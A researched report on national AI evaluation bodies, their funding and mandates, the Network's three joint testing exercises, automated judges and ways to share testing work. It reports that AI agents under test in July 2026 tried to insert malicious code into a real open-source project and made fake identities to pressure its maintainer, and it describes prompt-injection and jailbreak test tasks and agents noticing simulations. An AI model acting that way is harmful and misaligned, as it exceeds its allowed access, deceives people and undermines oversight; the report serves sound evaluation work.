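# How national AI evaluation bodies with unequal resources can divide their work

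## National AI evaluation bodies and the ways they can share work

A national AI evaluation body is a government institute or office that tests advanced AI models and advises its government on what they can do and what harm they could cause. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. Eight more countries and the European Union now have one or are building one. Their resources differ widely. The British institute employs more than a hundred technical staff, while Germany's began work in the summer of 2026 using the existing capacities of two other agencies. Yet they all have much the same models to test, because developers offer them across borders. This raises the question of which body should build the tests, which should run them, and when one government can use another's results.

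Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, examined the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that each is a technical body inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The institutes do research, help to develop standards and cooperate with other governments, and evaluation informs all of this work. Araujo and colleagues see an advantage in the lack of powers, since it spares the institutes the procedures and political disputes that come with regulation. However, an institute that finds a model dangerous cannot make the developer act on the finding. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, both evaluates models and regulates the AI market under the EU's AI Act.

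### How an evaluation works

An evaluation body first has to choose which risks to test for. By May 2024 the British institute had tested models for four things: whether they could help with cyber-attacks, whether they had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, whether they could carry out sequences of actions on their own, and how easily users could get round their safeguards. These tests need different experts and equipment, so the choice of risk determines much of an evaluation's cost.

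A body that chooses to work on cyber-attacks needs a test suite, which is a set of tasks or questions with rules for scoring the answers. One task might put the model in a practice computer network and ask it to break in and read a hidden file. The body can write such tasks itself, take over somebody else's, or work with a company that makes them. For chemistry, the American body worked with the company Scale AI. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first test suite from the partnership, to help government agencies judge the chemical risk from AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

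Evaluation bodies can have different degrees of access to models. Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, within the limits the developer sets for customers. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the files needed to run it. Permission to test a model before its release, called pre-deployment access, is scarcer. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, points out that institutes get access to companies' models only where the companies choose to cooperate, and may lose that cooperation if they criticise a company too forcefully. Legal powers to obtain a model differ by country.

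Once the body has access to the model, it has to get the model to show its full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. This includes choosing the wording of prompts, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets. The number of attempts alone can change a result substantially. A model that breaks into the practice network in 10% of single attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Two competent bodies could therefore correctly report 10% and 65% for the same model on the same task.

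Strong elicitation can also be dangerous. Evaluators often lower a model's safeguards and give it tools and open internet access, because ordinary conditions would hide some of its abilities. In July 2026, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the British institute was testing them. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and, by Wählisch's account, had not actively monitored it. A body that runs such tests needs strict controls on outside connections and people to watch the agents, which is a heavy demand on a small office.

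Some results are simple to score, such as whether the model read a hidden file. Free-text answers, such as advice on a chemical synthesis, need a human expert or an automated judge, which is an AI model that scores the answers or actions of the model under test. Results are also less precise when there are fewer tasks. If 50 tasks are a random sample of all the tasks an evaluator might have set, a success rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. A ten-point gap between two models may then be due to chance.

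A minister can learn very little from a score of 40% until somebody interprets it, for instance by comparing the model with skilled people or earlier models. Britain's AI Security Institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, whose developers keep the files to themselves. On cyber tasks, two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Governments can use this gap for planning because it gives them a rough idea of how soon an ability that first appears in a closed model will appear in an open-weight one.

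The body then advises, and may report to ministers, other agencies and the developer, who may fix a fault before release. Wählisch notes that if the developer doesn't want to fix it, the British institute has no sure way to insist on better protections, a later launch or a second round of tests. Companies can also cite a government's test in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found or what the company did about it, Wählisch adds. A foreign government that reads such a report may learn little more than that a test took place.

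### The Network

Ten of these bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). They come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, following a statement of intent from a summit in Seoul that May. They confirmed its current name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

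The founding text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), describes a forum for technical expertise with four areas of work. Members plan to share research, work towards common testing practices, develop shared approaches to interpreting tests, and include countries at all levels of development. The testing item mentions joint exercises and the exchange of results from domestic evaluations, which any division of labour would need. But the text uses the verbs "plan" and "intend" throughout, and qualifies each item with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". It does not oblige a member to run a test, hand over a result or act on another member's finding. As coordinator, the UK helps to shape the work but has no authority over the other nine members.

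The new name replaces "safety" with "measurement". That may make cooperation easier, since governments that disagree about how much risk to accept can still agree on how to measure an ability. Some of these governments do have different aims. The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In March, NIST (2026) listed the body's focus areas, which included the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, and the secure deployment of American AI. The list had no separate item for risks to the public.

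### Money, staff and mandates

The largest sums recorded here are British. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for the AI Security Institute in the multi-year 2025 settlement. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say how many years it would cover. Any combined annual figure would therefore be a guess.

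American funding is much smaller and is set year by year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a slightly higher current figure of $11.0 million and a request of $28.0 million for fiscal 2027. Congress has not settled the 2027 figure, and the stopgap law funding the government expires on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. A separate bill, which a House committee approved in June 2026, would put the center into law and authorise $20 million a year through 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million a year, but withdrew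 the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

The center is also changing. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the center as a "tiny" division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. The halt in publishing may matter most to other countries, because they cannot reuse findings they have no access to.

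Australia's institute is an example of a newer and poorer body. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations that argues for more money, puts the institute's funding at A$30 million over four years and the British institute's at 16 times as much. The ratio fits the two multi-year totals, £240 million and A$30 million, at about two Australian dollars to the pound. The piece credits this funding for the British institute's chance to test Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, before its release, which the Australian institute had no chance to do. Money is probably only part of the reason, since the British institute also started two years earlier and hired senior people from AI developers.

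Canada's C$50 million dates from 2024 and covers five years. The Canadian effort includes a research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) counts sixteen projects in the programme. Four of them belong to a British-led international funding coalition and receive C$165,000 each for a year. This is already a modest division of labour, in which one body leads a programme and a smaller one pays for part of it.

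Germany has no seat of its own in the Network. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), the institute starts virtually at the Federal Office for Information Security, which covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, which covers safety. It is to have no regulatory role. The government has not yet decided the limits of the institute's mandate, its permanent legal form or its location.

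The table compares these bodies. Many entries date from 2024 and may be out of date. A dash means that the sources listed in the last column don't include a figure, though the government concerned may well have published one.

| Body | Funding | Mandate | Technical staff and access to models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | £240m, multi-year (2025); a further £120m, period not stated (October 2026) | Research inside a ministry; no regulatory powers (2024) | Over 100 technical staff; priority access to top models | Civil Service World; HM Treasury; AI Security Institute; Araujo and colleagues |
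| United States: center within NIST | Up to $10m, annual (fiscal 2026); $28.0m requested for fiscal 2027 | Testing and standards; no regulatory powers (2024); not yet in statute (June 2026) | About a dozen staff in all (2024); to lead US testing of commercial systems under the 2027 request | Roll Call; Gates and Szakal; Araujo and colleagues |
| European Union: AI Office | €46.5m, set-up money (2024) | Regulates the AI market and evaluates models | Staff: —; has enforcement powers | Araujo and colleagues |
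| Canada: AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years (2024) | Evaluation and research | — | Araujo and colleagues; Brooks |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | A$30m over four years | Monitors risks; advises policymakers and regulators | Staff: —; no early access to Mythos (2026) | Pearls and Irritations |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | $37m, set-up money (2022); later funding unclear | Research | — | Araujo and colleagues |
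| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Unclear (2024) | Surveys, evaluation methods and standards; no regulatory powers (2024) | Staff: —; planned to use other institutes' evaluations (2024) | Araujo and colleagues |
| France: AI Evaluation Center | Unclear (2024) | Research, innovation and evaluation | — | Araujo and colleagues |
| South Korea and Kenya | — | Promote AI safety and evaluation under a government mandate (2024) | — | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
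| Germany (outside the ten) | — | Scientific and technical; no regulatory role (2026) | Draws on two existing agencies | Pralle and colleagues |
| India (outside the ten) | — | — | — | Wählisch |

### Three ways to divide the work

National AI evaluation bodies are too unequal to split the work into equal shares. A body without pre-deployment access cannot test unreleased models, whatever its budget. A staff of a dozen is too small to include specialists in biology, chemistry, hacking and the behaviour of autonomous agents and still have time to run the tests. Japan's institute accepted this early on, announcing that it would do no research and development of its own and planning to bring in research and evaluations from abroad. Araujo and colleagues expected the UK and the US to develop the tests, and thought that Canada and the EU might end up closer to Japan's position.

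The opposite approach, in which every body does everything, wastes staff time. Suppose *n* bodies each want to know about *k* risks from one new model. Let *B* be the staff time needed to build a test suite for one risk, and *R* the staff time needed to run it on the model and interpret the result. If every body does all the work itself, the total is *nk*(*B* + *R*). For illustration, if *B* is five staff-months and *R* is one, ten bodies testing for four risks would spend 240 staff-months, 200 of them building the same four suites ten times. The developer would also have to deal with ten sets of requests. Some repetition is useful because a second team may catch the first team's mistake, but ten teams are more than that purpose needs.

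Governments can reduce the total work by sharing test suites. One body builds a suite, or several build it together, and each body then runs it independently. The total work falls to *k*(*B* + *nR*), or 60 staff-months in the example. Each body has to trust the quality of the tasks and the scoring rules, but not another body's results. Each still needs access to the model and staff who can do the elicitation.

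Specialisation goes further by having each body take the lead on certain risks while the others use its findings. One might test for cyber-attacks and another for help with biological weapons. Each risk then needs one suite and one run, for a total of *k*(*B* + *R*), or 24 staff-months. A small body can contribute a great deal in one field without covering the rest. Work-sharing is a related arrangement in which several bodies each assess part of a single case, such as a new model, and exchange their reports. Unlike the standing assignments of specialisation, this division of work can change with every case.

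Under mutual recognition, the parties agree to accept each other's results or certificates without repeating the work. They need not decide in advance who tests what. If the British or Japanese institute has already tested a model, for example, its partners accept the result. The workload can also fall to 24 staff-months, provided that only one party tests each model for each risk.

All of these totals are lower bounds because they leave out the work of negotiating, checking one another's competence and adapting tests to other languages, and are based on the assumption that one good evaluation would meet every government's needs equally well. Governments can also combine the arrangements. Specialisation depends on some form of acceptance, because a body that leads on cyber-attacks saves the others no work if they repeat its tests.

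### What one body can accept from another

A national evaluation body can accept another body's test data, its assessment or its decision, and these are very different commitments. For example, if the British institute gives a model 100 cyber tasks and the model completes 40, an Australian official who receives the file could accept that result, the institute's assessment of what it means, or the institute's decision about the model.

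If Australia accepts the data, it takes the record of what the model did as accurate and draws its own conclusions. It can rescore the answers, discard tasks that are irrelevant to Australian networks and apply its own threshold for concern. To do this, it needs not only the figure of 40 but also the model version, the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts per task and the state of the safeguards. Without these conditions, a success rate can mislead badly, as the arithmetic of repeated attempts shows. Australia also needs staff who can interpret these records.

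Accepting the assessment means accepting the interpretation as well, for example a finding that the model would give substantial help to an unskilled attacker. Australia would then decide only what to do, such as whether to warn its banks. This is usually called reliance, where a body uses another's assessment as an input but makes its own decision. Reliance requires less work from the receiving body's staff but more trust, because the Australian official now depends on British judgement about what counts as substantial help and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities.

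A government that accepts another country's decision does not make its own. If the British government concluded that the model's safeguards were good enough for release, Australia would accept that conclusion without reviewing the question itself. This would make sense only if the two governments wanted protection from the same harms and tolerated about the same level of risk, and if Australian law gave some effect to a foreign conclusion. Most of the bodies in the table give advice and do not license models, so for now they can offer one another data and assessments but have few decisions to share.

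## The joint testing exercises of 2024 and 2025

The Network's members have published reports on three joint testing exercises, in which several evaluation bodies planned tests together and ran them on the same models. The first was a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered ten languages, and the third, in July 2025, covered AI agents. The members were mainly studying their own methods, to learn whether institutes in different countries would get the same result from the same test. In the summary of the second exercise, they asked readers not to use the scores to judge whether any model was safe to release. None of the exercises required a government to rely on another's findings, but the reports list who wrote the tasks, ran the models and checked the answers, so they show how these bodies have divided work in practice.

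### The pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot. In October and November 2024 they tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, with three public test suites. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about short texts, including some that can't be answered from the text, to catch models that make things up. MMMLU tests a model in fourteen languages. The institutes knew that the first two were probably too easy to separate good models from one another, but this didn't matter because they were comparing procedures.

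On GSM8K, the three teams used almost the same method. Each showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet Singapore recorded a score of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams then exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and the code that extracted its final answer. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than half of the errors in its first result came from the test set-up rather than the model.

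A score of 89.9% looks plausible by itself, so Singapore's team had little reason to doubt it until two other teams ran the same test.

The results on SQuAD 2.0 also differed, but because the teams prompted the model differently. The teams scored answers with the F1 measure, which combines precision *P* (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall *R* (how much of the correct answer the model gave) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The UK got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions.

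All three scores are correct, but they measure the model under different degrees of elicitation. A government that wants to know what a determined user could get out of the model needs the highest score, while one interested in ordinary use might prefer a lower one. Debugging cannot remove this gap. The institutes can only agree beforehand on how much effort to put into elicitation, or publish a range of scores with the methods that produced them.

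Only the American team ran MMMLU. The model did better in English than in any other language, and far better than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the team used examples of reasoning written in English for every language, which may have lowered the scores in other languages. The members concluded that native speakers should take part in such tests, and they built the second exercise around this idea.

### Ten languages

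Singapore and Japan led the main part of the second exercise, which is described in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili (Swahili). The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and had an automated judge score the answers. Reviewers at the institutes then scored the answers in the languages they knew, and their scores overrode the judge's when the two disagreed.

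The reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but both models stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English results in every language. On privacy, however, both did worse in English than in some other languages. Jailbreaking worked best overall, and intellectual property was the best protected category in most languages. Vij and colleagues name the two models but do not say which got which score, so a government whose agencies use one of them cannot act on the figures.

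Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants living in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the request was legal there. Better translation would not have solved this problem. Two governments can agree on what a model wrote and still disagree on whether the answer was acceptable, which is a practical reason to exchange the answers as well as the scores.

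The UK led a separate strand on cybersecurity, which used Mistral Large. It ran Cybench, a suite of 40 hacking tasks, in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each task in each language, for 800 runs. It also ran a suite that France had developed for internal use, an early case of one body building a test suite and another running it. This suite had 13,000 prompts, each attempted ten times, for 130,000 runs. Japan and South Korea supplied translations, and several members studied the logs. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members had learned from the pilot and agreed on their prompts and software before they started, which shortened the review.

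### Agents

Nine members took part in the third exercise, all except the United States. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of both.

In the Singaporean strand, two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The testers wrote simulated tools for the agents, such as a file reader and a search function, that had no effect on the outside world. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the request was harmless but easy to handle carelessly, such as to post a list of messages, one of which contained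 a password.

An agent passed a harmful task if it refused, and a harmless one if it did the work safely or asked about anything unclear. Refusing a harmless task outright counted as a failure. On average, the larger agent, a closed model, passed about 46% of tasks, and the smaller, open-weight one passed about 23%.

These figures mix failures of safety with failures of competence. Even in English, the agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they lacked the ability to do them. Canada's reviewers saw the same weakness in Farsi, where agents often began a harmful task but got stuck because they couldn't operate the tools. The reviewers expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved. A pass rate that combines safety and competence can therefore mislead a government that wants to measure only one of them.

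Small samples add to the uncertainty. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. The main results also come from a single run in each language. Still, some gaps between languages are probably real. South Korea's reviewers compared 239 pairs of results, each from the same task in English and Korean. The agent passed in English and failed in Korean in 50 pairs, and the reverse happened in nine.

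For the cybersecurity strand, the British, Australian and EU teams ran two open-weight models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier suite with 79 tasks. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), then changed one setting at a time. Teams from Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the logs, and the members divided this work to save effort.

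The choice of test suite made by far the largest difference. Model E solved about 67% of attempts on Intercode and 10% on Cybench. Most settings had little effect. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and the models usually worked around the loss of a tool. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did matter. As the teams raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. (Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their closing summary, apparently by mistake.) Using the same temperature for all models would therefore have looked fair but put one model at a disadvantage.

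The teams also found faults in the tests. One task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file's name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. Signs of a fault in the practice environment appeared in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Seah and colleagues think a more capable model would probably have worked around these faults, but that the faults may have lowered the scores. A body that adopts another's test suite also adopts its faults, and can find them only by reading the logs.

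### Automated judges and human reviewers

Automated judges could save small evaluation bodies a lot of work, because reading thousands of answers takes many hours and requires staff who, for some languages, are hard to find. In the second exercise, the automated judge's ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English and Kiswahili, the ratings differed on no more than 5% of answers.

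Most often, the judge had passed an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. For example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would need. The judge passed the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the detail would help the user run the test.

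The third exercise had two judges, and both disagreed with people more often. The disagreement rate ranged from 15% to 36% across languages for the larger judge and from 23% to 41% for the smaller one, and was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Agents are harder to judge than chatbots because the judge has to follow a series of actions. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In other cases, an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The reviewers counted this as a failure, but some judges did not.

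A judge can disagree with people often and still produce an accurate pass rate, because its mistakes can cancel out. If *a* is the share of answers that the judge passes and people fail, and *b* is the share that the judge fails and people pass, the disagreement rate is *a* + *b*, but the error in the pass rate is *a* − *b*. Japan's analysis of the English results includes large errors in both directions, which no single correction could fix. On 25 harmless tasks, a judge passed 72% of one agent's attempts where people passed 28%. On 38 tasks with hidden instructions, the same judge passed 26% of the other agent's attempts where people passed 66%.

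A judge's reliability also does not carry over from one test to the next. Kiswahili was one of the languages with little disagreement in the second exercise, but in the third the two judges' verdicts differed from those of Kenya's reviewers on 38% and 42% of tasks. The judges, tasks and tested models had all changed, so the two exercises are not directly comparable. But disagreement also varied greatly between agents within the third exercise. On the Kiswahili fraud tasks, the larger judge's verdicts differed from people's on 19.5% of one agent's attempts and 40.3% of the other's.

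Somebody who reads Kiswahili has to check an automated judge on a sample for each new kind of task, and probably for each new model, so an evaluation body can't approve the judge for Kiswahili once and let its partners keep using it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) now recommends checking automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample. These repeated checks give members with rare language skills a lasting role in joint work, even if they never run a model.

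### Who designed the tests and who ran the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) examines whether such a role is good enough. It argues that a body can contribute a great deal to an evaluation and still have little control over it. The paper distinguishes two kinds of control. Authority over design means deciding which harms to test for, which tasks to set, how to score the answers and how to write up the findings. Authority over infrastructure means controlling the computing power, data, money and model access that the evaluation needs.

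Authority over design has two levels. Some bodies set the rules of the whole test, while others add tasks or languages within rules that somebody else has set. Adan and colleagues combine the two kinds of authority into four configurations:

- In *extractive collaboration*, others control the infrastructure and most or all of the design. The evaluator supplies data, labour or a limited part of the design.
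- In *dependent innovation*, the evaluator designs the test but needs somebody else's resources to run it. AfroBench, a test suite for 64 African languages, ran on temporary credits from technology companies.
- In *constrained independence*, the evaluator controls the design and at least part of the infrastructure, but has too little money or staff to do much more.
- In *execution without design*, the evaluator runs tests that others have designed.

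Adan and colleagues applied this scheme to twelve African evaluation projects and then to the three joint exercises. In the African projects, evaluators who controlled only the design had at most partial independence. The two projects with high independence, one from Uganda and one from South Africa, controlled both. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions account for some of the link between control and independence, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

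Adan and colleagues recorded each member's role in each joint exercise. There are 29 records, ten for each of the first two exercises and nine for the third. Seven are blank because the pilot's report names only the three leaders. The table gives the totals for each member, starting with those that ran models most often.

| Member | Ran models | Led | Led or designed new parts | Exercises with a recorded role |
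|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| European Union | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Members led in eight of the 22 documented roles and ran models in all eight. They ran models in only five of the other 14 roles. So the bodies that set the rules also ran the tests, and most of the others worked on results that a leader had produced.

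Sources disagree about who led the third exercise in the table. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* lists Japan as a leader alongside the UK and Singapore. Seah and colleagues name only the UK and Singapore as leaders of the strands, and Adan and colleagues follow them. If the Australian account is right, Japan is an exception to the pattern because it led an exercise without any documented model runs.

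### Kenya and Canada

Kenya's part grew from one exercise to the next. In the second, its staff reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the tools the agents needed. The ten tasks made up about an eighth of all the fraud tasks. Kenya also translated the tasks into Kiswahili and helped analyse the cybersecurity logs, and four of its staff are named as authors. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, and Kenya's reviewers used Singapore's scoring guide. The reports do not mention Kenya running any models.

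Adan and colleagues therefore classify Kenya's role as extractive collaboration. The label seems too harsh, because they also apply it to a study of medical AI with no authors from African institutions, whereas Kenya's tasks brought risks that Kenyans had chosen into the shared test. The translators of the Hindi version kept these tasks but replaced the Kenyan mobile payment service M-Pesa with an Indian one. Kenya influenced what nine governments measured, although it had no say over the scoring and no documented way to repeat the test.

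Canada's role was much the same. Its staff translated and reviewed the Cantonese and Farsi material and worked on the cybersecurity logs, and there is no record that they ran the models either. But Canada, unlike Kenya, is a rich country. Adan and colleagues conclude that national income alone does not explain who runs the models, and that the organisation of the exercises also matters.

Canada may also not have wanted to run them, and the published reports cannot rule this out. Adan and colleagues worked only from documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everybody else's. A blank in their records means only that nobody reported a role. They also accept that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have specialised by agreement.

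The records of Japan and the United States make this explanation more plausible. Japan ran its own tests in the second exercise but has no documented runs in the third. The United States ran models in the pilot, only commented on the cybersecurity analysis in the second exercise, and did not take part in the third. Neither country had lost the ability to run a model in those few months, so a body's absence from the list of runners is weak evidence that it lacks the means. Singapore's prominence also has an ordinary explanation, because running the tests was partly its job. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reports that it co-led the Network's work on testing.

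A lack of means is more likely for Kenya than for Canada. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate for several years, but they found no public record of dedicated computing power. In the second exercise, both models were open-weight and Singapore made the test questions public, so Kenya could have repeated the whole Kiswahili test without anybody's permission if it had had the computing power and staff. More resources would have helped a good deal, although Adan and colleagues argue that resources on the same terms would not close the gap in control. Their argument is stronger for closed models, where the developer or a partner can end access at any time.

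Adan and colleagues also point out that the judges in the third exercise did worst in languages whose speakers had the least control over the tests. They do not claim a causal link, and the wider record gives little support for one. In the second exercise, the judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan helped lead the exercise, and Kiswahili was among the judge's better languages. In the third, Singapore reviewed the Hindi answers. A shortage of training data in some languages, or differences between the tasks, could explain the results equally well.

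A narrower claim still holds despite these objections: taking part in an exercise does not prove that a body could carry out the evaluation on its own. This matters for dividing the work because a leading body's partners need some way to catch its mistakes. Reviewers who receive only finished answers can notice a bad translation or a lenient judge, but they are much less likely to notice that a limit on the length of the model's reasoning has lowered a score by six points, as happened to Singapore in the pilot.

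For this purpose, someone other than the leader should run every test, but not every member has to. Adan and colleagues go further and propose that each participant get direct access to the models and lead its own strand. A body without enough specialists may be able to borrow them. Australia, which ran its own tests in both later exercises, drew on researchers from five outside organisations for the third exercise.

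### Since July 2025

Adan and colleagues had found no later exercise by the Network as of October 2026. The members have turned to written guidance instead. They presented their first best-practice document at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026 and planned to work next on guidance for testing agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which does not mention a fourth exercise.

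Two members, Singapore and South Korea, did continue on a smaller scale. In January 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) announced that they had finished a joint test of whether agents leak sensitive data in ordinary office work. The test had twelve tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, and covered five kinds of leak. The two institutes worked hard to make the tools and data realistic because some agents in the earlier exercises had detected that they were in a simulation.

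Singapore and South Korea also divided the work differently. They used the same scenarios, but each ran them with its own software and methods, as *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) explains. In South Korea's runs of two scenarios, the agents did 81% to 100% of the work correctly, but their safety scores were 61% to 89%. In Singapore's runs of one scenario, two models completed every task but never handled the data fully safely.

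Neither institute depended on the other to run the models, so each could check its partner's findings. The drawback, as the pilot showed, is that when two bodies use different methods and get different scores, they have to go through the logs together to find out whether the methods or the model's variability caused the gap.

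## Shared testing software, guidance and test questions

Evaluation bodies can save one another work without planning a joint exercise. One body can publish its testing software, advice on method, test questions or results, and others can use them when they need them. Software is the easiest to share. Results save the most work, but governments have more reasons to withhold them.

### Software

The UK's institute maintains a program called Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers one called Moonshot. Both send questions to a model, handle errors such as a lost connection, log the inputs and outputs, and include many public test suites. An institute that uses one of them has less code to write and fewer chances to make mistakes, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out in its best-practice document of July 2026.

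Programs like these make a test portable by keeping its parts separate. An institute that writes a hacking task specifies the instructions for the model, the practice network, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, but leaves the choice of model open. A second institute copies the files, enters the name of the model it wants to test, and runs the task without changing anything else. Both institutes can read the resulting log, so they can compare the model's answers step by step.

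Shared code might have prevented the largest error in the 2024 pilot, when faults in Singapore's set-up lowered its mathematics score by six points. But the teams noticed those faults only because their set-ups differed. If all three had run the same faulty code, they would have got similar low scores and had little reason to investigate. As an inexpensive safeguard, a partner could repeat a small sample of the tasks with code it wrote itself.

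The second institute still has to pay for computing. Agents in the third joint exercise could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At that limit, testing one model on 40 tasks, with ten attempts at each, would use a billion tokens. If a million tokens cost $5, the test would cost $5,000. Even a small office could afford that once, but perhaps not for every new model and change of settings. Governments can share some of this cost. In the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the two countries agreed to share computing resources, and the British institute agreed to share its priority access to a national computing facility for joint research.

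An institute that copies a task still needs access to a model and permission to test it. Two institutes that enter the same model's name may also test slightly different systems. Companies that host a model can limit the length of text it handles, or store its internal numbers less precisely to save computing, and either change can weaken it. The Network's members therefore advise evaluators to record which company hosted the model and to compare early results with published scores.

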